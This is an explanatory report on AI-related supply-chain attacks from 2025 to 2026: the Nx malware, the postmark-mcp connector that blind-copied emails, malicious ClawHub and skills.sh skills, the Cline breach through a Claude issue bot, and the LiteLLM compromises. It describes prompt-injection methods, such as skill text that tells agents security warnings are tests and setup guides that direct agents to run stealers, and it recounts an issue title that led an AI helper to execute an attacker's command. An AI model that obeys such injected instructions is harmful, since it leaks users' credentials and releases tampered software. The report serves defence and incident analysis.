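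Wiz expected attackers to make better use of agents later. In September 2026, Google described a cloud break-in in which attackers used an AI coding chatbot and went on to harvest credentials on a large scale in under six hours (Mitchell, 2026, *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops*). However, those attackers used their own AI rather than tools found on a victim's computer.

### From one stolen token to an AWS administrator account

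One company lost much more than leaked passwords. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* describes the intrusion, which Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigated in 2025. An employee opened a code editor with the Nx Console extension, which fetched the malicious version of Nx. The malware took the employee's GitHub token and posted it publicly, and someone used it to enter the company's GitHub account later that day.

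Two days after the infection, an intruder that Google tracks as UNC6426 began exploring the account with a tool that extracts secrets from build pipelines. The tool extracted the credentials of a service account, which is an account for programs rather than people. The company's pipeline could log in to AWS without a stored password because AWS accepted GitHub's confirmation of the pipeline's identity. UNC6426 used the service account to exploit this arrangement and obtained temporary AWS credentials with permissions broad enough to create a new administrator role.

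UNC6426 gained full administrator access in less than 72 hours. It copied files from the company's cloud storage, shut down production servers and databases, and decrypted application keys. It also made the company's internal repositories public under names like those used in the second wave. The company noticed the activity three days after the infection and removed the intruder's access.

Mandiant found that the malware had tried to use an AI tool on the employee's computer to search for files, but the intrusion started with the GitHub token. Google attributes the first use of that token to the unidentified group behind the Nx malware and the later steps to UNC6426. Since the token had been posted publicly, the two may be different people.

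### How Nx changed its releases

Strumpflohner calls it a critical mistake that anyone who got into the Nx repository could publish to npm. Before the attack, Nx's maintainers needed a second factor to log in to their accounts but not to publish a package, so the attacker could publish with the stolen token alone.

On 27 August, within a day of the first malicious release, Nx blocked token-based publishing for all its packages and moved them to trusted publishing, which npm had introduced less than four weeks earlier. Nx also required a person to approve each release with a second factor, to guard against an intruder inside the pipeline.

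The team replaced the repository's stored secrets and removed the faulty check from its older branches. A maintainer must now approve every pipeline run that an outside contributor triggers, even if the team has accepted that person's work before. Houwing had called this kind of rule controversial because it creates extra work for projects with many contributors, but thought it might have led someone to spot the malicious pull request.

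Nx also released a version of Nx Console that no longer installed the latest Nx to check its version number. It later added provenance checks to both Nx and Nx Console for when they run the latest version of Nx. Strumpflohner describes these checks as a way to confirm that the package came from a trusted environment, which npm had not required.

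## Malicious connectors and skills, 2025 to 2026

In 2025 and 2026, attackers made several malicious connectors and skills themselves, and people added them to unaltered agents. The provenance checks that Nx adopted do not help against this kind of attack.

### A connector that copied every email

Companies use Postmark to send email from their own software, such as receipts and password resets. In September 2025, an npm package called postmark-mcp let AI agents send messages through Postmark. The security company Koi found that the package's author had copied the code of Postmark's genuine connector from GitHub and published it on npm under the same name. The first 15 versions worked as promised. Version 1.0.16 added one line that blind-copied every outgoing email to an address the author controlled. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package*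 dates that version to 17 September.

If a user asked an agent to email an invoice, the model wrote a tool call with the right recipient, subject and text. The agent passed the call to the connector, a separate program, which built the email and added the extra address. Postmark's servers accepted the email, the connector reported success, and the model correctly told the user that the invoice had gone out. The model could not detect the copy, because the extra address was in neither its tool call nor the result it got back.

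A check of the model's tool calls would have found only ordinary requests. Endpoint monitoring would probably have missed the copying too, because the computer contacted Postmark's servers just as it did with the clean versions. But the address that received the copies appeared in the package's code and in logs of sent mail, and Koi told users to search those logs.

Koi's scanning software had flagged the change in version 1.0.16. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), the public malware record for the package, appeared on 26 September, nine days after the release. The author did not reply when Koi asked for an explanation, but deleted the package from npm. Copies already installed kept working. Postmark said it had no connection with the package and had never published its own connector on npm, so anyone who looked for one there could find only an imitation. It advised users to remove the package,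 check their email logs and consider replacing any credentials they had sent by email.

Nobody knows how many emails the author received. ThaiCERT reports just over 1,643 total downloads of the package, while Koi reports 1,500 a week. Both figures can be right only if nearly all the downloads came within about a week. Koi assumed that a fifth of its weekly figure represented active users and estimated 300 organisations and 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day, but called this a guess.

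### How a skill can do harm

Once registered in an agent configuration file, a connector runs as ordinary code, whereas a skill is mostly text for the model. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) distinguishes two ways a malicious skill can work. In the code channel, a bundled script uses the agent's access to files, networks or commands. In the instruction channel, the text directs the agent to do the harm itself.

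When an attack works through instructions to the model, a model that complies has to write the harmful command itself, so the command appears in the transcript. The blind copy in postmark-mcp never appeared there. If the attack uses a bundled script, the transcript may show only that the agent ran it.

Skills also differ from ordinary packages in how long they stay active and how they change, as *skills registry threat models* (2026) explains. A skill the user has forgotten can still influence the model through its description, and its full text, once loaded, stays in the conversation after the skill has finished its task. The skill can use any permission the user has already granted for the session. Many skills also have no fixed versions, so the agent fetches whatever is currently in the author's repository. The author can therefore change what later users receive without announcing a release.

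### Malicious skills on ClawHub

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that became popular in early 2026. People connect it to their email, calendars and messaging accounts, and extend it with skills from a public registry called ClawHub. Publishing a skill there required only an instruction file and a GitHub account at least a week old, according to Snyk (2026).

Koi (2026) checked all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones, of which 335 seemed to belong to a single campaign that it named ClawHavoc. They posed as cryptocurrency trackers, YouTube tools and automatic updaters, and some used misspellings of ClawHub's own name. Their documentation told the user to install another program first, a trick that could work on a person as easily as on an agent. On a Mac, the program was Atomic Stealer, malware that criminals rent for $500 to $1,000 a month to collect passwords, browser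 data and cryptocurrency wallets.

Of the other six skills, two contained a working search tool for a betting market, with a backdoor that opened whenever someone ran a search. Three included instructions for users to install a fake login program. One was disguised as a weather tool and sent the agent's settings file, which can hold keys, to an outside address.

Snyk's reviewers confirmed 76 malicious skills in a sample from ClawHub and skills.sh, another registry. All 76 contained malicious code, and 91% also contained prompt injection. Snyk argues that the injected text prepares the agent to run code it would otherwise reject, for instance by telling it that security warnings are only tests. This is plausible, but the percentages describe the skills' contents, and Snyk does not assume that they all succeeded. Snyk also found security flaws in 36.82% of skills, but that figure includes careless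 handling of keys by honest authors.

Later studies covered many more skills. *MalSkills* (2026) applied a new detector to seven registries and confirmed that 400 of the 620 skills it flagged were malicious. *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) combined automated analysis, test runs and manual review on a copy of ClawHub from April. Bhardwaj (2026), in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills*, cites another scan that found 157 confirmed malicious skills among 98,380.

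| Count | Skills examined | Confirmed malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, first audit | 2,857 on ClawHub | 341 | 11.9% |
| Snyk, 5 February 2026 | 3,984 on ClawHub and skills.sh | 76 | 1.9% |
| Koi, 16 February 2026 | More than 10,700 on ClawHub | 824 | Under 8% |
| *MalSkills*, published March 2026 | 150,108 in seven registries | 400 | 0.3% |
| *From Instructions to Exploits*, 20 April 2026 | 66,157 on ClawHub | 627 | 0.9% |

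The falling share does not prove that skills became safer, because the registries grew quickly, some removed malicious skills between counts, and the researchers used different methods. Bhardwaj points out that the security company Antiy's often-quoted total of 1,184 covers ClawHub's historical repository rather than the skills on offer at one time. Absolute numbers may still have been rising. *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools* (Palmer, 2026) reports that the security company ESET, which examined 900,000 skills, saw the number it blocked as malicious rise from about 600 to more than 3,000 in the first half of 2026. None of these counts measures how many people installed a malicious skill or lost anything.

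Most of the known cases use familiar methods. *MalSkillBench* (2026) classified 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and traced them largely to a few big campaigns with ordinary aims, such as stealing credentials. Some skills used methods that are only possible with an agent. One used the agent's automatic actions to keep itself running, and two others were written to redefine the agent's identity and goals.

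### Cloned skills that changed after six days

Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes a campaign on skills.sh that began with harmless copies, as postmark-mcp did, whereas the ClawHavoc skills were harmful when they appeared. On 2 July 2026, someone created a GitHub organisation with a name similar to that of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, and copied Paperclip's entire source code, including its skills. Skills.sh first recorded installs of the copied skills on 5 July. On 11 July, the attacker added an altered setup guide to them.

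The main skill files still described legitimate tasks. They directed the agent to the guide only when Paperclip needed installing or starting. The guide described the attacker's version as the only supported one and instructed the agent to download and run a program from the attacker's server. That program searched more than 100 places where developers keep credentials, including the settings of AI coding tools, and sent what it found to the attacker. Skills often split their text into several files so that the agent loads only what it needs, and here the split also kept the harmful step out of the file a reviewer would probably open first.

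The setup guide worked only if a model followed it. But the attacker also hid code in the copied Paperclip program on 6 July and added an install script on 30 July. Both could fetch the credential stealer without any decision by a model.

In July the same attacker released two Python packages with a similar stealer on PyPI. Researchers spotted the first in under two hours and the second within one hour. The altered skills were available for about three weeks and were on the registry's trending list before Zenity Labs found them on 1 August while running a large batch of skills in a test environment. Vercel, which runs skills.sh, and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, removed the listings and repositories within 12 hours of Zenity's report.

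By then, the install counters for this family of skills added up to more than 1.7 million. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* called these downloads in its headline but explained that they were not unique users. Someone who installed six of the skills was counted six times, and multiple installs were likely because the skills referred to one another and shared a repository. The total also includes installs from before 11 July, when the skills were still clean, although those early users could have received the altered guide in an update.

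An install also did not necessarily lead to a theft, because the setup guide could do harm only if the agent opened it and ran the program. Zenity Labs does not know how many victims there were. The install total is good evidence that the skills were prominent on the registry, but weak evidence of how much damage they did.

TechRadar reports that Zenity also found dozens of other malicious or dangerous skills and hundreds of empty package names that attackers had reserved for later use.

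### What the registries' scanners can and cannot recognise

*OpenClaw Adds VirusTotal Scanning to AI Agent Marketplace* (Underhill, 2026) describes the automatic scanning that ClawHub introduced in early February, after the first reports of malicious skills. ClawHub sends each new skill to VirusTotal, a Google service that compares files with known malware and uses a language model to summarise what the skill does. ClawHub approves skills that the model rates benign, puts a warning on suspicious ones and blocks downloads of malicious ones. It repeats the scan daily in case a clean skill changes.

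OpenClaw acknowledged at the launch that a harmful instruction in plain language "won't trigger a virus signature". Like the English instructions in Amazon Q, such text matches no known malware, and an attacker can word it in countless ways. The text may also direct the agent to install a program from a server the scanner never visits. In the Paperclip case, the skills contained only directions for fetching the stealer.

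Software that analyses meaning can catch such instructions, but many harmless skills also tell agents to read keys, run commands, install packages and contact outside services. *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026), which describes a library of skills for researchers, reports that several scanning rules flagged a possible theft when a skill read its own access key and used it to log in to its own service. A malicious skill would also read a key and contact a server. To tell the two apart, the scanner has to know whose key it is and whether the server belongs to the service that issued it.

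Scanners consequently disagree a great deal. *Context Matters* (2026) compared five of them on 27,111 skills from skills.sh. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 of the skills, but only 33 were flagged by all five. *After the Party* (2026) found that three scanners disagreed on 23,702 of 61,990 ClawHub skills. *Red Skills or Blue Skills?* (2026) collected skills from ClawHub and found that the available safety labels marked more than 30% of them as suspicious or malicious, compared with the roughly 1% that *From Instructions to Exploits* confirmed as malicious in April.

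The scanners disagree partly because they are designed to detect different things. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) covers 67,453 skills. Most of those with a final verdict of malicious had malware in their bundled code, and the scanner designed to find risky instructions flagged few of them. A single scanner's result is therefore weak evidence that a skill is safe or that its author meant harm.

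A model that checks skills for a registry has a further weakness, because the skills may contain instructions aimed at it. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Securing the AI Agent*, describe a scanner from the Chinese technology company Tencent that therefore treats everything it inspects as untrusted. They argue that fixed rules suit known software flaws, but that connectors and skills need analysis of what the code and text mean.

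### SkillGate's test of detection and cost

*SkillGate* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that checks a skill before the agent receives it. The program is meant to combine the speed of fixed rules with a model's judgement. It first searches the skill's text for 530 patterns associated with attacks and passes any skill that matches none. If it finds matches, it sends short extracts around each one to a language model, which rates the skill as safe, suspicious or malicious.

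The team tested SkillGate on 1,500 harmless skills from public repositories and 150 malicious ones written for the test. They compared it with ClawVet, which uses fixed rules, and with Cisco's SkillScanner, which can work with or without a model. The figures for SkillGate and for SkillScanner with a model are averages of three runs.

| Scanner | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged | Skills sent to a model |
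|---|---|---|---|
| SkillGate | 76.9% | 17 (1.13%) | 540 |
| SkillGate's patterns alone | 90.0% | 406 (27.1%) | None |
| ClawVet | 89.3% | 756 (50.4%) | None |
| SkillScanner, rules only | 47.3% | 261 (17.4%) | None |
| SkillScanner with a model | 18.0% | 11 (0.73%) | 1,650 |

The model removed most of the patterns' false alarms, but it also cleared about 20 malicious skills that the patterns had caught. Many of the 17 remaining false alarms came from encoded text in harmless programming examples, and only about three were severe enough to be blocked by a policy that blocks just the most serious findings.

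Sending extracts cut the model's input by 77%, from about 3.0 million tokens to 0.7 million. The check took 0.8 seconds per skill on average, compared with 6.3 seconds for SkillScanner with a model. Sending every skill in full raised detection only slightly, to 80.4%, and produced more false alarms.

SkillGate would probably do worse in practice. The test set was 9% malicious, roughly ten times the share that *From Instructions to Exploits* found on ClawHub. If 100 of 10,000 skills were malicious, the same detection and false-alarm rates would give 77 correct detections, 23 misses and about 112 false alarms, so most alarms would be wrong. The number of false alarms also varied from 7 to 24 between runs. The malicious examples were artificial, and Yang and colleagues assumed an attacker who did not know SkillGate was in use. A check at installation also can't catch a skill that turns harmful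 later unless the check runs again on each update.

### Copies and dependencies that outlast removal

Registries have removed many of the skills that researchers reported. Of the 627 malicious skills in *From Instructions to Exploits*, only 23 could still be identified on ClawHub by 15 July 2026, all with a warning label. But *MalSkills* found 262 previously unreported malicious skills on three registries, including ClawHub and skills.sh, that said they already ran security checks. Removing a listing also does not delete the skill from the computers of people who installed it, or from other repositories that have copied it.

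A skill can also bring in other skills, software packages and outside services, which may have problems of their own. In *Skills Are Not Islands*, Jia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured these dependencies across 1,434,046 skills. They started from the 1,640,440 skills listed on 6 June 2026 by SkillsMP, an index of public skills on GitHub, and downloaded those that were still accessible.

Few skills list their dependencies in machine-readable form, so the team wrote a program to find them in each skill's description, instructions and code. The program then looked for further dependencies of each one it found. To test it, two researchers independently recorded the dependencies of 500 skills by hand. The program scored 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1 that reflects both missed and false dependencies, while a general-purpose language model given the same task scored 0.52.

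The program found that 36.6% of all skills depend on something else, but only 1.4% have a field that could declare it. Among the skills with dependencies, 22.4% get software packages only through other skills. One web-design skill named three other skills and no packages, but depended indirectly on 1,754 packages. A skill's name doesn't reliably identify what it will load, because 58.7% of skills share a name with at least one other skill, usually one with different contents.

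Jia and colleagues then looked for components that earlier reports had identified as malicious. They found 194 skills linked to a known malicious skill. For 26 of these (13.4%), the link ran only through dependencies, so a reviewer who read only the skill would have missed it. The percentage refers to the 194 linked skills, though the paper's wording could suggest that it refers to all skills. Jia and colleagues also searched for suspicious patterns of text and code, and describe the matches as reasons for an audit rather than confirmed faults.

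Several of the links led back to earlier attacks. Eighty-one skills depended on Nx, 53 of them only through other components. They did not necessarily install the malicious versions from August 2025, but the team found that installation instructions often did not pin a version. A repository unconnected with ClawHub still held copies of a ClawHavoc skill that imitated the registry's own name, and the team reported them to its developers. Another skill still referred to postmark-mcp more than eight months after its author deleted the package from npm.

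## Cline, February 2026: a coding agent that installed a second agent

On 17 February 2026, someone used a stolen publish token to release an altered version, 2.3.0, of Cline's command-line tool on npm. Cline is an open-source coding agent that also comes as an editor extension. Installing the altered version also installed OpenClaw, the agent whose skill registry the ClawHavoc campaign had targeted. The attacker had not changed either agent's own code. The token had probably leaked through a third AI system, a Claude-based helper that answered bug reports in Cline's repository.

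### Eight hours on npm

The release appeared at 11:26 UTC. According to Cline's *Post-mortem*, the attacker's only changes were a new version number and an added install script that fetched the latest version of OpenClaw. The installation did not involve a model. Cline compared the package with its previous release, 2.2.3, and found the program itself identical byte for byte.

Cline published a clean version, 2.4.0, at 19:23 and deprecated 2.3.0 seven minutes later. Deprecating a version makes npm warn people about it but doesn't delete it. *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* (Plate, 2026) noted that npm still had the altered files afterwards.

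Likhith (2026), in *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected*, reports that StepSecurity's monitoring flagged the release after 14 minutes, well within those eight hours. Unlike earlier releases, it had been published from a user account rather than Cline's build pipeline, and it had no provenance. Plate's company, Endor Labs, detected the same two differences and the new install script by comparing the release with the previous one. As with Nx, the registry's own records contained warning signs, but npm continued to install the release.

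Likhith estimates about 4,000 downloads. Plate gives 418,545 for the 30 days up to the attack, or roughly 4,600 every eight hours on average, so the estimate is close to ordinary demand. The estimate counts downloads rather than people. Some of the installations did succeed, and The Hacker News quotes Microsoft's threat intelligence team, which saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day.

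Cline says that nobody gained access to user data. That fits what the script did, although Cline examined the package, not users' computers. Nobody has established who published the release or why.

### Legitimate software that nobody had asked for

OSV has two entries for this release that classify it differently. *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), which carries Cline's own advisory, rates the severity as low and describes OpenClaw as a legitimate project whose installation was "not authorized or intended". *MAL-2026-1380* (2026) repeats that description under the title "Malicious code in cline".

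Security researchers were similarly divided. Likhith calls OpenClaw particularly dangerous to install on someone's computer. It can run commands and read the user's files, including stored keys, and its background service keeps running after a restart or after the user removes Cline. Plate thinks the attack was more like a prank, because the script neither set up nor started that service.

Plate's view of the immediate danger is better supported. OpenClaw's installation guide lists installing the package and setting up the service as separate steps, and the altered Cline release only installed the package. Likhith also mentions a serious flaw in OpenClaw versions before 2026.1.29, but the script fetched the latest version, which already had the fix. Users of Cline 2.3.0 therefore had a second agent installed, but it was not running and had no accounts connected to it. Plate saw no need for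 users to replace their passwords or keys.

The installation was still unacceptable. Two days later, Microsoft's *Running OpenClaw safely* (2026) warned that OpenClaw has limited built-in security controls, can download and run skills from outside sources, and acts with whatever credentials it has been given. An organisation might have decided against OpenClaw for these reasons and then found it on its developers' laptops. Updating Cline did not remove OpenClaw, so users had to uninstall it separately.

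Someone published a release under Cline's name without permission and used it to run a command on other people's computers. Cline is therefore best classified as a compromised tool in this incident, even if the command installed something harmless.

### How the token probably leaked

On 21 December 2025, Cline added an automated helper to its GitHub repository. Whenever somebody opened an issue (a bug report or request), the helper started Claude to read it and respond. The settings let any GitHub user trigger the helper and let Claude run shell commands. Cline has since called this "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

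Adnan Khan, the researcher who had also spotted the flaw at Nx, found the problem within days. Khan's *Clinejection* describes a test on a copy of the repository. He put an instruction in an issue title, and Claude followed it in every attempt. The command Claude wrote looked like a routine package installation, but it ran code from a package whose contents Claude had not seen. This was prompt injection, whereas at Nx the title of a pull request had run directly as a command.

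The helper had no publish tokens and could not change Cline's source code. But it shared a cache, a store of files that build jobs reuse, with the job that released Cline's nightly test versions. An attacker who controlled the helper could tamper with the cache to take control of the nightly job, which held publish tokens. Khan explains that these tokens were as powerful as the ones for regular releases, because the extension marketplaces tie a token to a publisher rather than to one extension, and Cline used the same npm package for nightly and regular versions of its command-line tool.

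Cline has confirmed that this route existed and that the 17 February release used a token the flaw had exposed. It has been less definite about whether the thief took this route. Its post-mortem describes what an attacker "could" do at each step and includes no log of a session in which Claude followed instructions in a stranger's issue.

The evidence that someone did so comes mainly from Khan. He found odd failures in Cline's nightly release jobs between 31 January and 3 February, with a trace characteristic of a tool he had published to demonstrate attacks on build caches. Khan first wrote that it was "unclear" whether the intruder had come in through the issue helper, though it was the most obvious path. He later became more certain, and Briefly's *AI coding assistant Cline compromised, installs OpenClaw* quotes him saying that "a different actor" had found his proof of concept in his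 test repository and used it against Cline. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, an outside reconstruction, reaches the same conclusion and describes the attacker as a bug hunter.

The helper is by far the most likely explanation. The tampered jobs, the dates and the later use of a real token all fit it, and nobody has proposed another. It is less clear whether one person did everything. Khan writes only that whoever published 2.3.0 was "presumably" the actor who exploited the flaw.

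### Thirty-nine days of unanswered reports

Khan reported the flaw privately on 1 January and kept trying to reach Cline for more than five weeks. The dates below come from his account and Cline's.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 December 2025 | Cline adds the issue helper |
| 1 January 2026 | Khan reports the flaw through GitHub's private channel and by email |
| 8 January | Khan emails a Cline developer, after another researcher has asked the team on Discord |
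| 18 January | Khan sends a message to Cline's chief executive on X |
| 31 January to 3 February | Nightly release jobs fail in a way that suggests tampering |
| 7 February | Khan emails again and gets an automatic ticket number |
| 9 February | Khan publishes; Cline removes the helper within 30 minutes |
| 10 February | An anonymous sender tells Khan that stolen Cline credentials still work |
| 11 February | Cline tells Khan that it has revoked every token |
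| 17 February | Someone publishes version 2.3.0 |

If the failed jobs mark the theft, the attacker had the tokens about a month after Khan's first report and a week before his article. In that case, Cline could have prevented the theft by acting on the private report, and the article can't have caused it. Khan is harder to excuse for his test material, which by his account showed the attacker what to do. However, the security company Aikido had already warned publicly that text in an issue could make AI helpers in GitHub pipelines act against their owners, and Khan says its description matched Cline's settings exactly.

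Cline admitted to Khan that its response time had been "unacceptable".

### A token that survived its revocation

After Khan's article appeared, Cline replaced its tokens for the Visual Studio Marketplace and Open VSX. On npm, it deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one active. Cline had checked the result on npm's page for managing an organisation's tokens, which showed none active, but that page did not list the exposed token.

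The sender of the anonymous email claimed to hold working credentials for both npm and Open VSX, and Khan passed this on to Cline. Cline answered that any token issued earlier was "revoked and no longer valid" and that an audit had found no unauthorised releases. The audit was correct, but it could only show that nobody had used the token yet. Six days later someone did, and Cline wrote to Khan that he had been right. The claim about Open VSX remains unconfirmed. Cline says it replaced its Open VSX token on 9 February, and a later audit of every release up to 17 February found nothing unauthorised on either extension marketplace.

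Cline had also told Khan that its production releases needed a maintainer's approval, which reduced the risk. But anyone with the npm token could bypass Cline's release process, including that approval, and upload a package directly, much as the token stolen from Amazon let its holder skip code review.

Cline now releases on npm only through trusted publishing and keeps no long-lived npm tokens. Accounts differ on how much of this was new. Likhith writes that all earlier legitimate releases had used trusted publishing. Plate, who compared 2.3.0 with a nightly version, concludes that Cline had turned on trusted publishing but had apparently not followed npm's recommendation to turn off token publishing. According to Khan's article, the nightly job still held an npm token in early February, so Cline may have switched only shortly before the attack. Trusted publishing did not protect users while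 npm still accepted the old token.

Cline removed its AI helpers and says that any future ones will be read-only, with no shell access. It stopped using caches in jobs that handle publishing credentials. Staff who revoke a credential must now test that it has stopped working instead of relying on a management page. When Cline published the post-mortem, it was still working on a formal process, with deadlines, for answering security reports.

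### The same weakness in the makers' own repositories

Later research makes it hard to blame the theft on Cline's carelessness alone, even though Cline had given its helper unusually generous permissions. Elad Meged of Novee Security tested the GitHub versions of Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex with default settings in Anthropic's, Google's and OpenAI's own repositories. Underhill (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*, reports that a single issue from an outsider could start an attack, and that the consequences included stolen credentials and a possible compromise of released software.

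Witts (2026), in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex*, reports that in all three tools, one part of the software marked something as safe, and a later part relied on that label while holding more power than the first decision had allowed for. In Codex, for example, a first stage could write to an instruction file that a second stage, with greater permissions, then loaded as trusted. OpenAI split the stages into separate jobs. In Gemini CLI, commands could read secrets that the tool was supposed to hide from them. Google gave the flaw the maximum severity score of 10 and changed which material the tool trusts when no person is present.

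Claude Code's case is the most relevant to Cline's repairs. Meged found three flaws, each after Anthropic had fixed the previous one. Even after Anthropic removed the helper's shell access, he extracted secrets through read-only commands that the tool approved automatically. Khan had recommended that Cline restrict its helper to reading files and running a few necessary GitHub commands, and Cline has adopted a similar rule for the future. The rule removes the easiest attack, but Meged's result shows that a read-only helper may still leak any secret it can reach. Keeping publishing credentials away from the helper, and from every job that shares files with it, protects them even when an attacker fools the model.

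GMO Flatt Security had separately found that outsiders could bypass a check on who may trigger Claude Code's GitHub helper, and used the issue helper in Anthropic's own repository as its example. The makers have patched all the flaws Meged reported. Unlike the Cline attack, these were demonstrations by researchers, and no altered release reached users through them.

In November, with OpenAI's consent, Worty and Madder (2026) disclosed in *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining* that an AI helper that labelled issues had given them control over publishing the official Codex package on npm.

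## LiteLLM and codexui-android, 2026: software that holds the keys to the model

LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that lets a program use models from many providers through one interface. In 2026, attackers twice released malicious versions under its name. In March they used stolen publishing credentials, as Cline's attacker had a month earlier, and in October they used LiteLLM's own build pipeline. In May 2026, a security researcher reported that codexui-android, a web interface for Codex, was sending its users' login tokens to an outside server.

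### What a gateway can reach

Some developers build LiteLLM into an application as a Python library. Organisations can also run it as a server that many applications share, and the server may then store keys for several model providers. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026) points out that an intruder on such a server can reach more credentials than one on a typical application's machine.

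The gateway also handles requests and answers in readable form, because the user's encrypted connection ends there and the gateway opens a second one to the provider. According to *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026), a malicious gateway can copy secrets out of the traffic or rewrite a model's tool calls. A coding agent that received a rewritten call could carry it out as if the model had written it.

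Stealing keys is the simplest of these attacks, because the attacker needs access only once and can use the keys from anywhere. Reading or changing the traffic requires the attacker's code to stay in the gateway while people use it.

### A security scanner that could read the publishing credentials

LiteLLM's build pipeline ran Trivy, a free tool that checks software for known vulnerabilities. On 19 March 2026, attackers released an altered version of Trivy, and the pipeline later ran it because LiteLLM had not pinned the scanner. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) describes two other weaknesses. Every step of the pipeline shared one environment, and that environment held permanent credentials for publishing to PyPI and other registries, which the scanner could read even though it didn't need them.

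On 24 March, the attackers uploaded version 1.82.7 directly to PyPI at 10:39 UTC and version 1.82.8 thirteen minutes later. In 1.82.7, the malicious code was in one of the gateway server's files and ran when a program loaded that part of LiteLLM. Version 1.82.8 also added a file that Python processes at startup, so the code ran whenever any Python program started in that installation, even if the program didn't use LiteLLM.

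Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) describes what the code did next, none of which involved a model. It collected login keys, cloud credentials, database passwords, environment variables, cryptocurrency wallets and secrets from build pipelines, then encrypted them and sent them to a web address resembling LiteLLM's own. It also installed a background program that repeatedly checked another server for more code to run. If it found a suitable credential for Kubernetes, a system that runs applications across many servers, it tried to spread to those servers.

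A bug in the malware exposed the attack. Callum McMahon, an engineer at the AI research company FutureSearch, was using the Cursor editor to test an MCP server that installed LiteLLM as a dependency. The startup file in LiteLLM 1.82.8 launched a second Python process, which read the same file and launched another, and so on until the computer ran out of memory. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) reports that the company used Claude Code to help find the cause, and that LiteLLM's GitHub repository had no release matching the package.

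McMahon's public report appeared at 11:48 UTC. According to Snyk, the attackers buried it within an hour under 88 comments, which they posted from 73 stolen developer accounts in less than two minutes. They also used a LiteLLM maintainer's account to close the report. The integrity check in Python's installer would not have flagged the files, because the attackers had published the checksums along with them.

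### Forty minutes or two and a half hours

LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them, but PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives two hours and 32 minutes. PyPI's figure is more credible because PyPI imposed the quarantine and received its first report 79 minutes after the upload, which was already later than LiteLLM's figure allows. LiteLLM warns that anyone who installed or upgraded the package between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC may be affected.

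Users downloaded the two versions more than 119,000 times. PyPI puts LiteLLM's normal rate at about 1,700 installations a minute, which would give around 258,000 over the period of exposure. It concludes that 40% to 50% of installations fetched the latest version instead of a pinned one. As in the earlier cases, the download count does not measure the number of victims.

People who ran the gateway from LiteLLM's official Docker image, a package containing the server and its dependencies, escaped the March attack because the image used pinned versions. Those at risk included developers and build pipelines that installed LiteLLM only as a dependency of another package. Snyk lists ten projects that filed fixes or reports that day to keep the two versions out. Attackers had not altered those projects, but people who installed them could have received the malware too.

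LiteLLM replaced its credentials and paused releases. It compared the releases from 1.78.0 to 1.82.6 with their source code and found them clean. On 30 March, it published version 1.83.0 from a new pipeline that ran testing, scanning and publishing in separate environments. It also adopted trusted publishing on PyPI and began signing its Docker images.

### From Trivy to LiteLLM in five days

Snyk and Datadog attribute the March attack to TeamPCP, a group active since at least December 2025. In each attack, the group stole credentials that it could use to reach other projects. After compromising Trivy, it released a worm, a self-spreading program that used stolen npm tokens to publish infected versions of other packages. On 23 March, the group altered tools from the security company Checkmarx, including two editor extensions on Open VSX. It compromised LiteLLM the next day, and on 27 March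 it released malicious versions of telnyx, a telephony library.

The best technical evidence for a single operator is that the malware in the Trivy, Checkmarx and LiteLLM attacks encrypted stolen data with the same public key, according to Snyk. Only someone with the matching private key could read that data, so an unrelated group would have gained nothing by copying the malware unchanged. LiteLLM's own early statement said only that the incident "may be linked" to Trivy.

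LiteLLM was the only library for working with AI models among the affected packages that Datadog listed, which suggests that the group was collecting credentials wherever it could rather than targeting AI in particular. Snyk notes that the group mainly targeted tools that need broad access to other systems, and a gateway with several providers' keys fits that description as well as a security scanner does.

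### October: a malicious release from the real pipeline

LiteLLM's new defences addressed the theft of a publish token, but the second attack began with a different credential. In *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, Jensen and Wang (2026) explain that on 27 May somebody at LiteLLM accidentally put a master key in a public repository. The key gave access to an experimental system in which AI agents proposed changes to code. Staff soon noticed, removed the file and marked the exposed keys for revocation, but they never revoked the master key.

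On 10 October, an intruder used it to enter the system and found a GitHub token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation. The intruder used that token to run jobs that collected more secrets, including two engineers' tokens. The intruder searched LiteLLM's other internal systems mainly for keys to model providers.

A release normally needed approval from a special account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. Earlier that week, the company had relaxed this rule to speed up releases, so that any engineer could start one and any other could approve it. The intruder used the owner's token to point the release system at a malicious repository, then started the release as one engineer and approved it as another. Jensen and Wang argue that the stricter rule might not have stopped the attack, because the intruder could have used the owner's token to remove it. Removing it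 would have left more conspicuous entries in the audit log, though.

The pipeline published version 1.107.0 at about 11:40 UTC on 21 October, and LiteLLM noticed shortly before 13:00. PyPI's copy stayed available until 13:23. The Docker images stayed available until 14:20 because staff had to wake the people who could remove them. The official Docker image had been a safe choice in March, but this time it carried the malware. LiteLLM acknowledged that its own pipeline had "built, signed and published" the release. Trusted publishing could not help because the package came from the authorised pipeline.

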